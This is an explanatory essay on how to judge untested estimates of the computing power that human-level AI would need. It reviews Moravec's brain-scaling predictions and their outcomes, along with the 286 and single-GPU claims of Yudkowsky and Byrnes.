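# How to judge untested estimates of the computing power AI needs

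## What an estimate of AI's compute needs claims

An estimate of AI's compute needs is a claim about how much computing power ("compute") an artificial intelligence (AI) would need to reach some level of ability, usually a human's. Researchers have published such estimates since at least the 1990s, and they differ enormously. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. At the other extreme, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, gives about a 10% chance that training a sufficiently powerful system with the methods of 2020 would take more computation than all animal brains have performed since neurons first evolved. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from people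 answering different questions.

Forecasters want to know how much compute AI needs because, as Alexander explains in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), they can combine that figure with the growth of available compute to get an arrival date by simple division. Regulators want to know because rules that rely on monitoring hardware look plausible if a human-level system needs thousands of high-end chips, but much less plausible if it runs on one gaming PC.

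### The units

The basic unit of computing work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. FLOP measure the amount of work, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure how fast a computer does it. The two are easy to confuse.

Take the RTX 4090, an Nvidia graphics card for gaming PCs. It can perform about 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s, or 83 trillion operations every second. A year has about 3.15×10^7 seconds, so a card at full speed all year gets through

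8.3×10^13 FLOP/s × 3.15×10^7 s ≈ 2.6×10^21 FLOP.

OpenAI used about 3.1×10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. At peak speed, one card would need about 120 years to do that much computation, and 120 cards would need one year. Real programs rarely keep a card at its peak, so they would usually take longer. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, also warns that memory capacity, or the bandwidth to move data in and out of memory, can limit a task long before arithmetic speed does.

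An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. GPT-3's training took about two orders of magnitude more work than the card does in a year, or about 100 times as much. Most estimates of AI's compute needs are accurate to an order of magnitude at best, so a factor of two or three between two estimates isn't meaningful.

### Four choices behind one number

"How much compute does AI need?" has no answer until somebody settles four things.

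An estimate may be for running a system or for training it. Running compute is the rate, in FLOP/s, needed to run a finished system at a given speed (thinking at a fifth of human speed takes about a fifth of the rate needed for human speed). Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce the system. The total is large because training means running the system over and over. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned from about five million games. How training compute relates to running compute is disputed. Byrnes points out that a newborn takes twenty years to become a competent engineer, so the "training" takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. He contrasts this with Holden Karnofsky's claim that the ratio for AI is "several hundred million". The ratio also changes with model size. Barak (2022), in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*,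 estimates that a language model 100 times larger takes about 100 times as much compute to run but 10,000 times as much to train, because a larger model also needs more data.

Estimates also differ in whether they describe the first system that works or one that engineers have refined for years. The first system might barely run on the world's largest computing cluster, and a few years later the same ability might need far less hardware. Byrnes asks about the point three years after the method becomes widely known. The corresponding question on the forecasting site Metaculus is about five years after the first demonstration. Cotra allows researchers roughly two to five years to get a first system working.

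Estimates also differ in which ability they consider. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, loosely means a system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, but Barak finds people using the term for things as different as a perfect score on an IQ test, a system that could replace above-average workers in many industries, and a conscious or malicious superintelligence. Carlsmith asks about any cognitive task the human brain can perform. Cotra asks about "transformative AI", which would have an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Byrnes asks about a machine that can invent new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could.

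An estimate for a harder target can be lower than one for an easier target. Byrnes considers 10^14 FLOP/s more than enough for AI at von Neumann's level. In early 2023 the median forecast on Metaculus was 3×10^17 FLOP/s, about three and a half orders of magnitude higher, for a test that set a much lower bar. Byrnes suspects that a language model might pass the Metaculus test by brute force if it were made vastly larger. He thinks reaching von Neumann's level will take new ideas, and he expects systems built on those ideas to need little computing power to run. He says this explanation is a guess, and it only works for someone who shares his view of where AI research is heading.

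The last choice is how much knowledge of algorithms to assume. Carlsmith's figures assume the right software, however hard that may be to write. Cotra's assume the algorithms of 2020, and she expects the requirement to fall in later years. Yudkowsky has given two estimates that differ only in who writes the program. The 286 is his estimate for a program written by a superintelligence. For programs written by humans, he would not be surprised if progress leveled off at about a home computer from 1995, after perhaps a hundred or a thousand years.

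Carlsmith and Cotra, who were colleagues at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated different quantities. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain. That is a rate, for running a system with ideal software. Cotra estimates the total computation needed to train a system with the software of 2020, and her medians for the cases she considers most seriously run from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. Her figures are numerically at least sixteen orders of magnitude larger than his, yet she uses his analysis as an input. She starts from a brain at about 10^15 FLOP/s, allows the machine ten times as much, and then multiplies by the amount of experience the machine would need. At 10^16 FLOP/s, a total of 10^31 FLOP is about 30 million years of running. Someone who finds 10^31 absurd may accept Carlsmith's estimate and object only to the 30 million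 years.

### Why nobody can test the number directly

Building a system that everyone accepted as AGI and measuring the computing power it used would show that this amount is enough, but not that it is necessary. If the system ran on 10^17 FLOP/s, a better program might still need only 10^14.

Carlsmith compares this to building a bridge when the only model is an old bridge across the same river. Counting the old bridge's bricks shows how many are enough, but not the fewest that would work, because one example can't establish the limits of bridge-building.

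Video-game emulators, programs that imitate an old console on a modern PC, show how large the gap can be between enough computing power and the minimum needed. Byrnes cites a programmer who tried to imitate the 1990 Super Nintendo perfectly and struggled to get his program to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC. The console ran at about 3 megahertz, a thousand times slower. Less exact emulators that were good enough to play had worked on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Someone who had seen only the perfect emulator would have correctly concluded that 3 gigahertz was enough, but couldn't have known that less than a hundredth of that could run the same games.

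A failed attempt is even less informative. If a company uses 10^25 FLOP and the result falls short of human ability, the amount of compute may have been too small, or the algorithm or data may have been wrong. To show that an amount is necessary, someone would have to rule out every program that uses less, including those nobody has thought of yet.

Cotra does treat the fact that nobody had yet built transformative AI as evidence. The largest training run she knew of from 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. Many companies could have paid for that and more, and if it had been enough for transformative AI, she argues, one of them would probably have built it. So she sets the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP to about zero and reduces the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller reductions for larger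 amounts. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the companies would have known what to train, and it applies only to the methods of 2020. Cotra allows that later methods may need less than 10^23 FLOP.

### The evidence that authors use instead

Some authors measure a part and scale up to the whole. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated how much computing a robot's vision program would need to match the retina, then multiplied by the relative size of the brain. Researchers can check the retina estimate against working programs, but nobody can check whether matching the rest of the brain would take as much computing for its size. Moravec acknowledged that his estimates "depend on analogy and extrapolation".

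Nearly every estimate relies on analogy, because it has to apply a number from biology to machines. Cotra compares human technology with nature in general. An informal survey by Paul Christiano, an adviser on her project, found that artefacts tend to use one to three orders of magnitude more energy than their natural counterparts and to cost three to five orders of magnitude more to manufacture. That gives her a reason to expect machines to do worse than brains, and some idea of how much worse, though the pattern may not hold for minds.

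Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Carlsmith uses it to calculate that an ideal computer running on 20 watts, about what the brain uses, could perform at most about 7×10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. He thinks matching the brain is unlikely to require more than this, but he does not claim that physics proves it, because the brain need not do anything like ordinary FLOP, and in theory a computer can perform very complicated computations while erasing very few bits.

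An estimate can also start from existing AI systems by extending scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's error to its size and the amount of its training data. Dewey (2021) did this in *Fermi estimate of future training runs*. A year later he added a note that the page already felt out of date, because newer models were getting their best results from more data, while he had assumed larger models. Barak guesses that a system able to do many people's jobs would need to be at least 10 to 100 times larger than the language models of 2022. He takes that to mean 10 to 100 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), at roughly one FLOP per parameter each time the model runs, and he thinks that imitating one person would take 100,000 to a million runs an hour. These figures give between 3×10^14 and 3×10^16 FLOP/s, inside the range of 10^13 to 10^17 that Carlsmith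 got from the biology of the brain. The match is encouraging but only weak support, because Barak also considered the size of the brain when he picked his factor.

Finally, some estimates rest on expert judgement. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and reports no consensus among them. The Metaculus median came from 108 forecasters, and Byrnes could find only one who had left a specific argument for so high a number. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) describes how the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who has praised Cotra's model, replaced her biological figures with his own estimates of the compute that AGI requires. His estimates may well be better than hers, but they are harder to criticise because outsiders have fewer steps to inspect.

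Some of these estimates depend on others. Cotra, Dewey and Byrnes all start from Carlsmith's work on the brain, and Dewey also relies heavily on Cotra. If Carlsmith is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the parts of the other estimates that rely on his work are wrong by the same factor, so agreement among the estimates is not evidence that he is right.

### Bounds and best guesses

An upper bound is an amount of compute that would be enough, and may be far more than needed. A lower bound is an amount below which the AI cannot work. A central estimate is the author's best guess, usually a median, which the true amount is equally likely to be above or below.

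The field has many upper bounds and hardly any lower ones because it is easier to show that an amount of computing power is enough than that it is necessary. Byrnes calls his 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. Dewey estimates that a model with between 2×10^12 and 2×10^16 parameters should be able to do anything a human brain does in a second or less, and he expects much smaller models to manage many of those tasks. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is also an upper bound, but he thinks it only more likely than not to be enough, and he adds that the true minimum could be below all his figures. To establish a lower bound, someone has to identify work that no program could avoid. One critic of the 286 claim tried to do this for systems that have to see, arguing that watching live video takes at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame, which is already more than the chip can manage.

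Reading an upper bound as a best guess makes its author sound more pessimistic about AI than he is. Other figures estimate how much computing power a budget could buy, not how much AI needs. Dewey's range of 10^28 to 10^34 FLOP, for example, is what $1 billion to $100 billion might buy for a single training run over the following few decades.

An estimate of compute also leaves out the other things AI needs. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends Cotra's work but grants that she calculates as if compute were the only major obstacle, which he doubts. Suitable training data may be very hard to find, in which case plenty of compute would not help. A breakthrough in algorithms could also make most of that compute unnecessary. He therefore uses her results to judge which dates for transformative AI would surprise him, not to predict the most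 likely year.

| Author and year | Published figure | Quantity | Type of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 100 million MIPS (10^14 instructions per second) | Running compute to match overall human behaviour; central estimate | Measurement of a part, scaled up |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^15 FLOP/s, within a range of 10^13–10^17 | Running compute to match the brain, given the right software; probably enough | Brain biology, with expert judgement |
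| Cotra, 2020 | About 10^16 FLOP/s | Running compute for transformative AI; central estimate | Analogy with the brain |
| Cotra, 2020 | About 10^31–10^38 FLOP | Training compute for transformative AI with 2020 algorithms; medians | Analogy, plus extrapolation from trained systems |
| Cotra, 2020 | About 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP | Computation in one human upbringing and in all of animal evolution; reference points for training | Analogy |
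| Barak, 2022 | At least 10–100 times the language models of 2022 | Model size for a system that can do many people's jobs | Extrapolation from trained systems |
| Byrnes, 2023 | 10^14 FLOP/s | Running compute for von Neumann-level AGI after years of refinement; upper bound | Brain biology, adjusted downwards |
| Metaculus forecasters, 2023 | 3×10^17 FLOP/s | Running compute for human-parity AGI five years after its first demonstration; median | Judgement |
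| Yudkowsky, quoted in 2023 | A 286 chip, or a home computer from 1995 | Running compute with a superintelligence, or with mature human science, writing the software | Judgement |

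## Early predictions scaled up from part of the brain, and how they turned out

### Turing's figure for storage

One of the earliest estimates of what a thinking machine would need was about memory, not speed. Turing (1950) believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program a computer with about 10^9 bits (125 megabytes) of storage to play the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought the computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

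Turing started from estimates of the brain's storage, which then ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He favoured the low end and thought most of the space probably held visual memories, so he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10^9. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica at 2×10^9. He saw no need for faster machines, because the parts of a 1950 computer that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The remaining task was programming, and at his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty people working for fifty years could produce the 10^9 digits, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

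This is thin support. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and said the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and trying the experiment. By 1998 the largest supercomputers could hold a trillion bytes, about 8,000 times his figure, but no program of the time could play the game to his standard. His figure of 10^9 digits may still be enough, but having that much storage didn't produce the program, and Turing had already called programming the main problem.

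### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had something that Turing lacked. He had working programs that did roughly the same job as a well-understood piece of nervous tissue, the retina at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave the human retina, and each signals differences in light over space or time in one small patch of the image. In his 1998 paper Moravec treated each signal as the detection of an edge or a movement, and he reckoned that the retina processes about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to make one such detection, so matching the retina would take

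10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions per second.

That is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). He took the brain to be 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^8 MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, for the whole brain.

Anatomists had measured the number of fibres and the size of the brain, and the 100 instructions came from experience with real programs. The untested step is the last one, multiplying by the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's, and even that ratio is rough. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. If it were a full square centimetre, the brain would be only 30,000 times larger than the retina.

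The estimate also assumes very good software. Dividing 10^14 instructions per second among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec thought this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He assumed instead that efficient programs would reproduce what about a thousand neurons do together. Such programs existed for the retina, but nobody knew how to write them for most of the brain.

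Moravec found some reassurance for his estimate in the brain's memory capacity. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 10^8 megabytes. Computers had long had about one megabyte for every MIPS, so that much memory seemed to match 10^8 MIPS. But one byte per synapse was a convenient assumption, and Moravec recognised that the usual ratio exists because people configure computers to respond at human speed, so the agreement adds little. His figure for the brain's memory is also near the top of the range Turing considered, and about 800,000 times what Turing thought the imitation game would need.

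The figure of 10^14 was Moravec's third estimate in about 25 years. He began in the early 1970s with about 10^12 operations per second, based on an estimate of the number of switching operations in the brain, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). He raised the figure to 10^13 in his 1988 book *Mind Children*.

Moravec's estimate for the retina barely changed between 1978 and 1998. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) reported that one simple filtering operation on a million-pixel picture took at least 160 seconds on a PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories. A PDP-10 ran at just under 1 MIPS, so this was roughly 160 instructions per pixel, close to the 100 he used in 1998. In *Mind Children* he estimated the retina's processing at 10^9 operations per second, and he used the same figure in 1998.

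The tenfold increase between 1988 and 1998 came only from a change in scaling. By his own account, Moravec scaled from the retina to the brain by neuron count in 1988 and by volume in 1998, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He had no new measurement of how much the brain computes. His account also doesn't fully explain the 1988 estimate of 10^13. The 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, and scaling by that ratio of 1,000 would give 10^12. To get 10^13 he must have used a ratio of about 10,000, which he doesn't explain. With the 1998 counts, scaling by volume instead of neuron count raises the estimate a hundredfold.

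Anders Sandberg, commenting alongside Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, thought the retina and the cortex differ too much to compare by volume. The retina has to be a thin sheet, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute far more. He preferred to count neurons, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too small. This seems backwards, because if the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina by neuron count, it needs less computing than Moravec said.

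Sandberg's other calculation gives a higher figure. He divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns of neurons with 10^14 links between them. If each link carries about 100 signals a second and each signal takes one instruction to handle, the total is 10^16 instructions per second. Scaling up from the retina by number of neurons gives 10^12, so two reasonable methods differ by a factor of 10,000. Moravec's figure of 10^14 is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale.

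Moravec defended scaling by volume with an argument from evolution. Two small neurons use about as much material and energy as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to get the most computing out of each unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells. He granted that the retina is atypical because it must be thin and transparent. His estimate would be too high if evolution had therefore packed the retina more densely than the rest of the brain, but too low if the rest of the brain, free of that constraint, had evolved better designs. He also objected to counting signals, since the same number of signals can do very different amounts of useful work in different structures. This criticism of Sandberg's method seems right to me, but it applies equally to Moravec's own figure from the 1970s.

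### The check against Deep Blue

In 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and Moravec used the match to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second on special-purpose chips. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed to run about 3×10^12 instructions per second, or 3 million MIPS, to match it. That is 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and concluded that the close match supported the estimate.

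But the 1/30 comes only from the comparison itself. At best, Deep Blue's speed gives the product of two unknowns, the brain's total computing power and the share of it that a champion can apply to chess. Kasparov's share would have been about 1/3 if the brain's total were the 1988 figure of 10^13, and about 1/3,000 if it were Sandberg's 10^16. Moravec could have called either share plausible, the first because Kasparov was perhaps the best player ever and the second because chess is so unlike anything the brain evolved to do.

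Comparing Deep Blue with Kasparov could have exposed only an enormous error in Moravec's estimate. If a machine had needed more than 10^14 instructions per second to play as well as Kasparov, Kasparov's efficiency would have come out above 1, and the estimate would have looked too low. Even then, Moravec could have blamed the program, because Deep Blue searched vast numbers of positions in a way that no human player does. A champion-level program running on 1 MIPS would have implied an efficiency of one part in 100 million, which is hard to believe, but there was no agreed point at which an efficiency became too low. A proper test would have needed an estimate of Kasparov's efficiency from some other source, preferably before the match.

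The 1/30 also depends on the chess software of the 1990s. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Paul Christiano described a comparison in which a modern program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less computing than the actual winner, Fritz. If the same saving applied to Deep Blue, matching Kasparov would take about 6×10^10 instructions per second, and the estimate of his efficiency would drop to about 1/1,500.

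### What Moravec predicted

Moravec combined his estimates of the brain's computing power with the falling price of computers to predict dates. People still disagree about what he predicted would happen by those dates.

Yudkowsky's essay is partly an invented dialogue in which Moravec, speaking in 1988, predicts "strong AI" for around 2010 because supercomputers will by then perform 10^13 operations per second. In the comments, Christiano called this uncharitable and probably a misreading. In the passage he identified as the source of the 2010 date, Moravec expects the price of 10^13 operations per second to fall to $10 million in a supercomputer before 2010 and to $1,000 in a personal computer by 2030. Christiano took Moravec to expect AI to transform the world at some point between those years, with wide uncertainty. Another commenter, who writes as gwern, read Moravec as saying only that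 human-level computing power would cost $1,000 in the 2020s, without committing to how long researchers would then need to turn it into AI.

They were partly talking about different works. Christiano's passage comes from *Mind Children*, while gwern's summary fits the 1998 paper. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might well have improved a wrong argument in the ten years between the two.

Christiano is right about the 2010 date. The passage is about the power and price of a computer. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) says he had predicted in *Mind Children* that $10,000 personal computers would reach humanlike performance in forty years, which means 2028. The 1998 paper also explains that he didn't expect the first big enough supercomputer to become the first humanlike machine, because it would be too valuable for scientific work and there were already plenty of humans.

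But gwern's reading doesn't fit everything Moravec wrote. A third commenter, Lukas Finnveden, quotes page 60 of *Mind Children*, where Moravec says that a thousandfold error in relating neurons to computations would shift "the predicted arrival time of fully intelligent machines" by a mere 20 years. That is a prediction about machines with minds, whatever else the book says about hardware. (It also makes him less sure of himself than Yudkowsky's character, for whom a thousandfold error costs only ten years.)

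In 1998 Moravec did put some time between the arrival of cheap hardware and that of human-level AI. In the paper he expected suitable computers in the 2020s, while in the preface he projected humanlike competence in $1,000 machines in forty years, so around 2038. But in a reply to Hanson the same year, he sketched a model in which a thousand researchers achieve full human-level AI in the same year that an ordinary workstation reaches 10^8 MIPS. And his 2004 page, which he introduced as a history of his predictions for human-level robotic intelligence, is mostly a list of hardware dates. He seems to have thought cheap hardware and human-level AI would arrive at nearly the same time, so it is fair to say that he predicted human-level AI for about 2028 in the first book and about 2038 in the second.

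He tied them together because, he argued, AI progress stalled from 1960 to 1990 while AI programs still had only about 1 MIPS. Computers kept getting faster in those years, but budgets shrank and researchers moved to cheaper machines. Programs that read print, recognised speech and steered vehicles along roads began to work once they had 10 and then 100 MIPS.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec had drawn his examples from an unusual group of fields. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought processor speed was the obstacle. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much knowledge a program contained, and faster computers give no particular reason to expect progress on those. Hanson also asked whether Moravec would accept the obvious consequence of his view, that funders should fire most AI researchers and buy supercomputers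 for the rest.

Moravec used his model to test cutting all but ten of the researchers while keeping the budget fixed. Each remaining researcher gets a supercomputer, and the hardware for full AI is ready in year 14 instead of year 20. He then said that ten people couldn't do enough trial and error in that time. Hanson replied that the model would have to include how many trials AI needs and how the number of researchers affects them. I think this is the weak point in all of Moravec's dates for AI, because he had a measured trend for hardware but nothing comparable for the research.

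### How the predictions turned out

| Made | Prediction | Outcome as of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Human equivalence in perhaps ten years, given a crash program costing billions of dollars | Nobody paid for the program |
| 1988 | 10^13 operations per second in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 | Right: it existed by 2004, for about $6 million |
| 1988 | 10^13 operations per second in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030 | Right or nearly right by 2022, depending on how strictly one takes the price |
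| 1998 | 10^14 instructions per second in a home computer before 2030 | Nearly there by 2022 for arithmetic, far short for memory |
| 1998 | Factory vehicles that find their way through unmapped areas by about 2000 | Still in development at Moravec's company in 2004 |
| 1998 | Multipurpose "universal" robots by 2010 | Wrong |
| 1988 | Humanlike performance on personal computers in about 2028 | Not due yet |
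| 1998 | Humanlike competence in $1,000 computers in about 2038 | Not due yet |

The hardware predictions did well. Moravec wrote in April 2004 that several supercomputers had already passed 10^13 operations per second, so the date of 2008 given in Yudkowsky's essay is too late. One of these machines, at Virginia Tech, consisted of 1,100 Macintosh computers wired together for about $6 million. Moravec's prediction therefore came true at least six years early and at well under the price he predicted.

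Moravec's predictions for home computers can be compared with the RTX 4090 graphics card, which went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600. Its 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s is more than eight times his 1988 target and just short of his 1998 one. This comparison is somewhat generous to Moravec, because he counted general instructions on standard benchmarks, while the card's figure is its peak rate at one kind of arithmetic. The card alone also cost more than $1,000, though he later remembered the price in his 1988 prediction as $10,000, which would easily cover the card and the rest of the computer.

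Memory is a bigger problem. Moravec thought a human-equivalent computer would need about 100 million megabytes of memory to go with its 10^8 MIPS. The card has about 24,000 megabytes, roughly four thousand times too little. He had expected the ratio of memory to speed to stay the same as in earlier computers, but graphics cards have much less memory for their speed. Anyone who says that his human-equivalent computer is already on sale is considering only its speed.

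Moravec's hardware dates depended on computing continuing to get cheaper quickly, and it did, though more slowly than he hoped. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) put personal computers at just over 100 MIPS in 1997 and said their power was doubling every year. At that rate, they would have reached 10^8 MIPS around 2017. The actual increase from the 1997 level to the RTX 4090, 25 years later, works out to a doubling about every 15 months. He had allowed until 2030, which left room for this slower growth.

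The robot predictions are the only ones in the table that test whether abilities follow hardware and whose dates have passed, and they did badly. *Mind Children* suggested that mobile robots would soon be helping around the house, but ten years later Moravec conceded that there were none. He then promised self-navigating factory vehicles by about 2000, and had a business plan for them. In 2004 his company was still building them, with onboard computers that ran about 10^9 operations per second, the amount he had estimated for the retina. The product was late even though the processors were fast enough by his own estimate. He had warned in the same preface that his time scale was probably "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

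*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, credits the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, with predicting in about 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. Like Moravec, they based their dates on how many operations per second the brain performs and when computers would match that rate. Neither date has passed.

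The group thinks this way of forecasting has "a surprisingly good track record", and that all three men's predictions seem to compare well with what their contemporaries would probably have said. It also says Moravec predicted AGI for 2010 and then revised the date to 2040, repeating a reading of *Mind Children* that the book doesn't support. Correcting this helps the group's case because it removes the only clear miss.

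Moravec does compare well with his contemporaries, as far as we can tell. He remembered John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, insisting in the 1970s that existing computers were powerful enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec thought researchers needed about a million times more computing power. In the 1990s, he said, many experienced researchers expected to wait centuries. But he was a party to these arguments and is our only source for them here, and AI Futures Project is guessing at what other people would "probably" have said.

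I would count the three forecasts as little more than one piece of evidence. They all compared the brain with a computer and relied on computing power continuing to get cheaper, so they would all have been wrong if chip progress had stopped in 2005. There is also a risk of selection bias. People look back at Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg because their dates still look reasonable, and could easily forget someone who used the same method and named 1995.

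Even if human-level AI arrives on one of their dates, it will be weak evidence that they were right about how much computing power it needs, because a very wrong figure for the brain could still give a reasonable date. At one doubling every 15 months, computing power grows by a factor of 10,000 in only about 17 years. If an RTX 4090 counts as 10^14 operations per second in 2022, a forecaster in 1998 who guessed that rate of progress correctly would have predicted hardware matching the brain in about 2014 if he thought the brain performed 10^12 operations per second, and in about 2030 if he thought it performed 10^16.

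## Claims that a single home computer would be enough

The lowest estimates are for a program that nobody has written, so nobody can measure how much computing power it uses. Their supporters argue from what any such program would have to do, from what the brain does, or from how much less computing power other tasks needed once somebody understood them.

### A 286 or a home computer from 1995

Yudkowsky made his remarks about the 286 and the 1995 home computer when the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him how much improvement people could get out of existing hardware through algorithms alone. Ngo mentioned an OpenAI estimate of a 44-fold gain over seven years. Yudkowsky's one reservation about the 286 was that its fine motor control might be worse than a person's. Byrnes, who quotes the exchange in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, knows of no written justification for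 either claim.

A 286 carried out perhaps two million instructions per second, so a program for it would have to match the brain with almost nine orders of magnitude less computing power than Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. For a 1995 home computer, the gap is about seven orders of magnitude. At OpenAI's rate, better algorithms would close that gap in about 30 years, much sooner than the hundred or thousand years Yudkowsky allows. But his claims are about how far algorithms can improve, and we can't infer that limit from a rate of improvement.

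Intel's 286 chips can't process ordinary live video, however they are programmed. Video of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames per second delivers about 9 million pixels every second, so three operations on each pixel come to about 28 million a second. The 286 ran at no more than about 12 million clock cycles a second, and most instructions took several cycles. It could process video of 100 by 100 pixels at ten frames per second, which would leave about 12 clock cycles for each pixel. This argument sets a lower bound only on the computing power needed for seeing, since blind people are as intelligent as anyone else.

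Byrnes also doubts that a 286 has enough memory. It can address only 16 MB, and his hunch is that the world is too complicated for 16 MB of stored knowledge to be enough. A program could save space by recomputing things when it needed them, but the chip is probably too slow for that. Turing allowed eight times as much memory for five minutes of conversation. Nobody has measured how much a mind has to know, so the objection rests on a guess. It also applies to the 1995 computer, which usually came with 8 or 16 MB, although its owner could add more.

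One of Byrnes's commenters defended the 1995 computer by pointing out that it can store the genome of the bacterium *Pelagibacter ubique*, about 1.3 million base pairs, along with a simple model of its largest protein. The commenter thought this might be enough for an AI to design better hardware and move to it. That is a different and much weaker claim, because an AI that only has to design better hardware could take years over each thought.

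### Reasons to expect less than the brain uses

Yudkowsky does give reasons for a more modest claim, of which he is very confident. He thinks someone who really understood minds could build one as capable as a human's using fewer operations per second than the brain puts to good use.

His first reason is serial speed. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can take no more than about 100 steps in a row in a moment of perception, while chips can do billions. A machine that does 1,000 operations one after another can imitate 1,000 operations done side by side, but the reverse isn't generally true, because some steps need the result of the step before. The brain may therefore spend enormous numbers of parallel operations on jobs that a fast serial machine could do with much less computation. The brain is also less precise. Its synapses are noisy, so exact 16-bit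 addition would take more synapses than transistors.

Yudkowsky also argues that biology is inefficient, especially at complicated things it has only recently started doing. ATP synthase, an enzyme over 1.5 billion years old, may be close to 100% energy-efficient. The brain's computation uses roughly half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. General intelligence is much younger than neurons, and he concludes that the brain's software is less than 1% efficient.

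These are good reasons to expect some saving, but they don't show how large it is. Serial speed helps only when the work can be arranged as a chain of steps, and a program that looks for edges in a million patches of an image still has to check every patch, and can do so in any order. The energy figure shows that each operation in the brain uses too much energy, but not that the brain performs too many operations. Yudkowsky gets the second claim by assuming that evolution produced an inefficient design in both respects. Even if he is right about the 1%, that guarantees a saving of only two orders of magnitude, from 10^15 FLOP/s to 10^13. A gaming PC can manage that, but a 286 is almost seven orders of magnitude too slow.

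Other writers dispute that the brain is inefficient. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* rejects Yudkowsky's view of the brain's hardware, and *Contra Yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* describes brains as "already reasonably pareto-efficient", meaning that improving them on one measure would make them worse on another. A commenter on the second essay disagreed with its conclusion but still expected better software to bring only a 10- to 1,000-fold improvement before slow and expensive hardware changes became necessary.

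Chess is the best example of a task that takes far less computing power than the human brain has. In 2018 Paul Christiano pointed out that playing chess much better than any human takes a "brain" far smaller than an insect's. Byrnes checked this roughly and found it plausible, since a superhuman chess network probably has under 50 million parameters while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. Christiano found it conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for science, could beat humans at science. He also thought that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, by an unknown amount. Researchers know how little computing power chess takes because they have written programs that play it, but they have no such program for science.

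### Byrnes's estimate for one graphics card

Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a gaming PC with one RTX 4090 can run an AI with von Neumann's ability at human speed, and an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC sold in 2033 can run one at no less than a fifth of human speed. Both figures allow about three years of refinement. He chose the card because it is too common for governments to keep track of. People had bought about 130,000 by early 2023, mostly for their own gaming PCs. His argument about regulation is the same whether the card is just enough or a thousand times more than enough.

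He starts from one of Carlsmith's methods, which counts the signals ("spikes") that pass through synapses each second and multiplies by the computing needed for each.

| Step | Carlsmith | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14–10^15 | 10^14 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1–1 | Closer to 0.1 than to 1 |
| Spikes through synapses per second | 10^13–10^15 | 10^13–10^14 |
| FLOP per spike | 1–100 | 1 |
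| FLOP/s for the brain | 10^13–10^17 | 10^13–10^14 |
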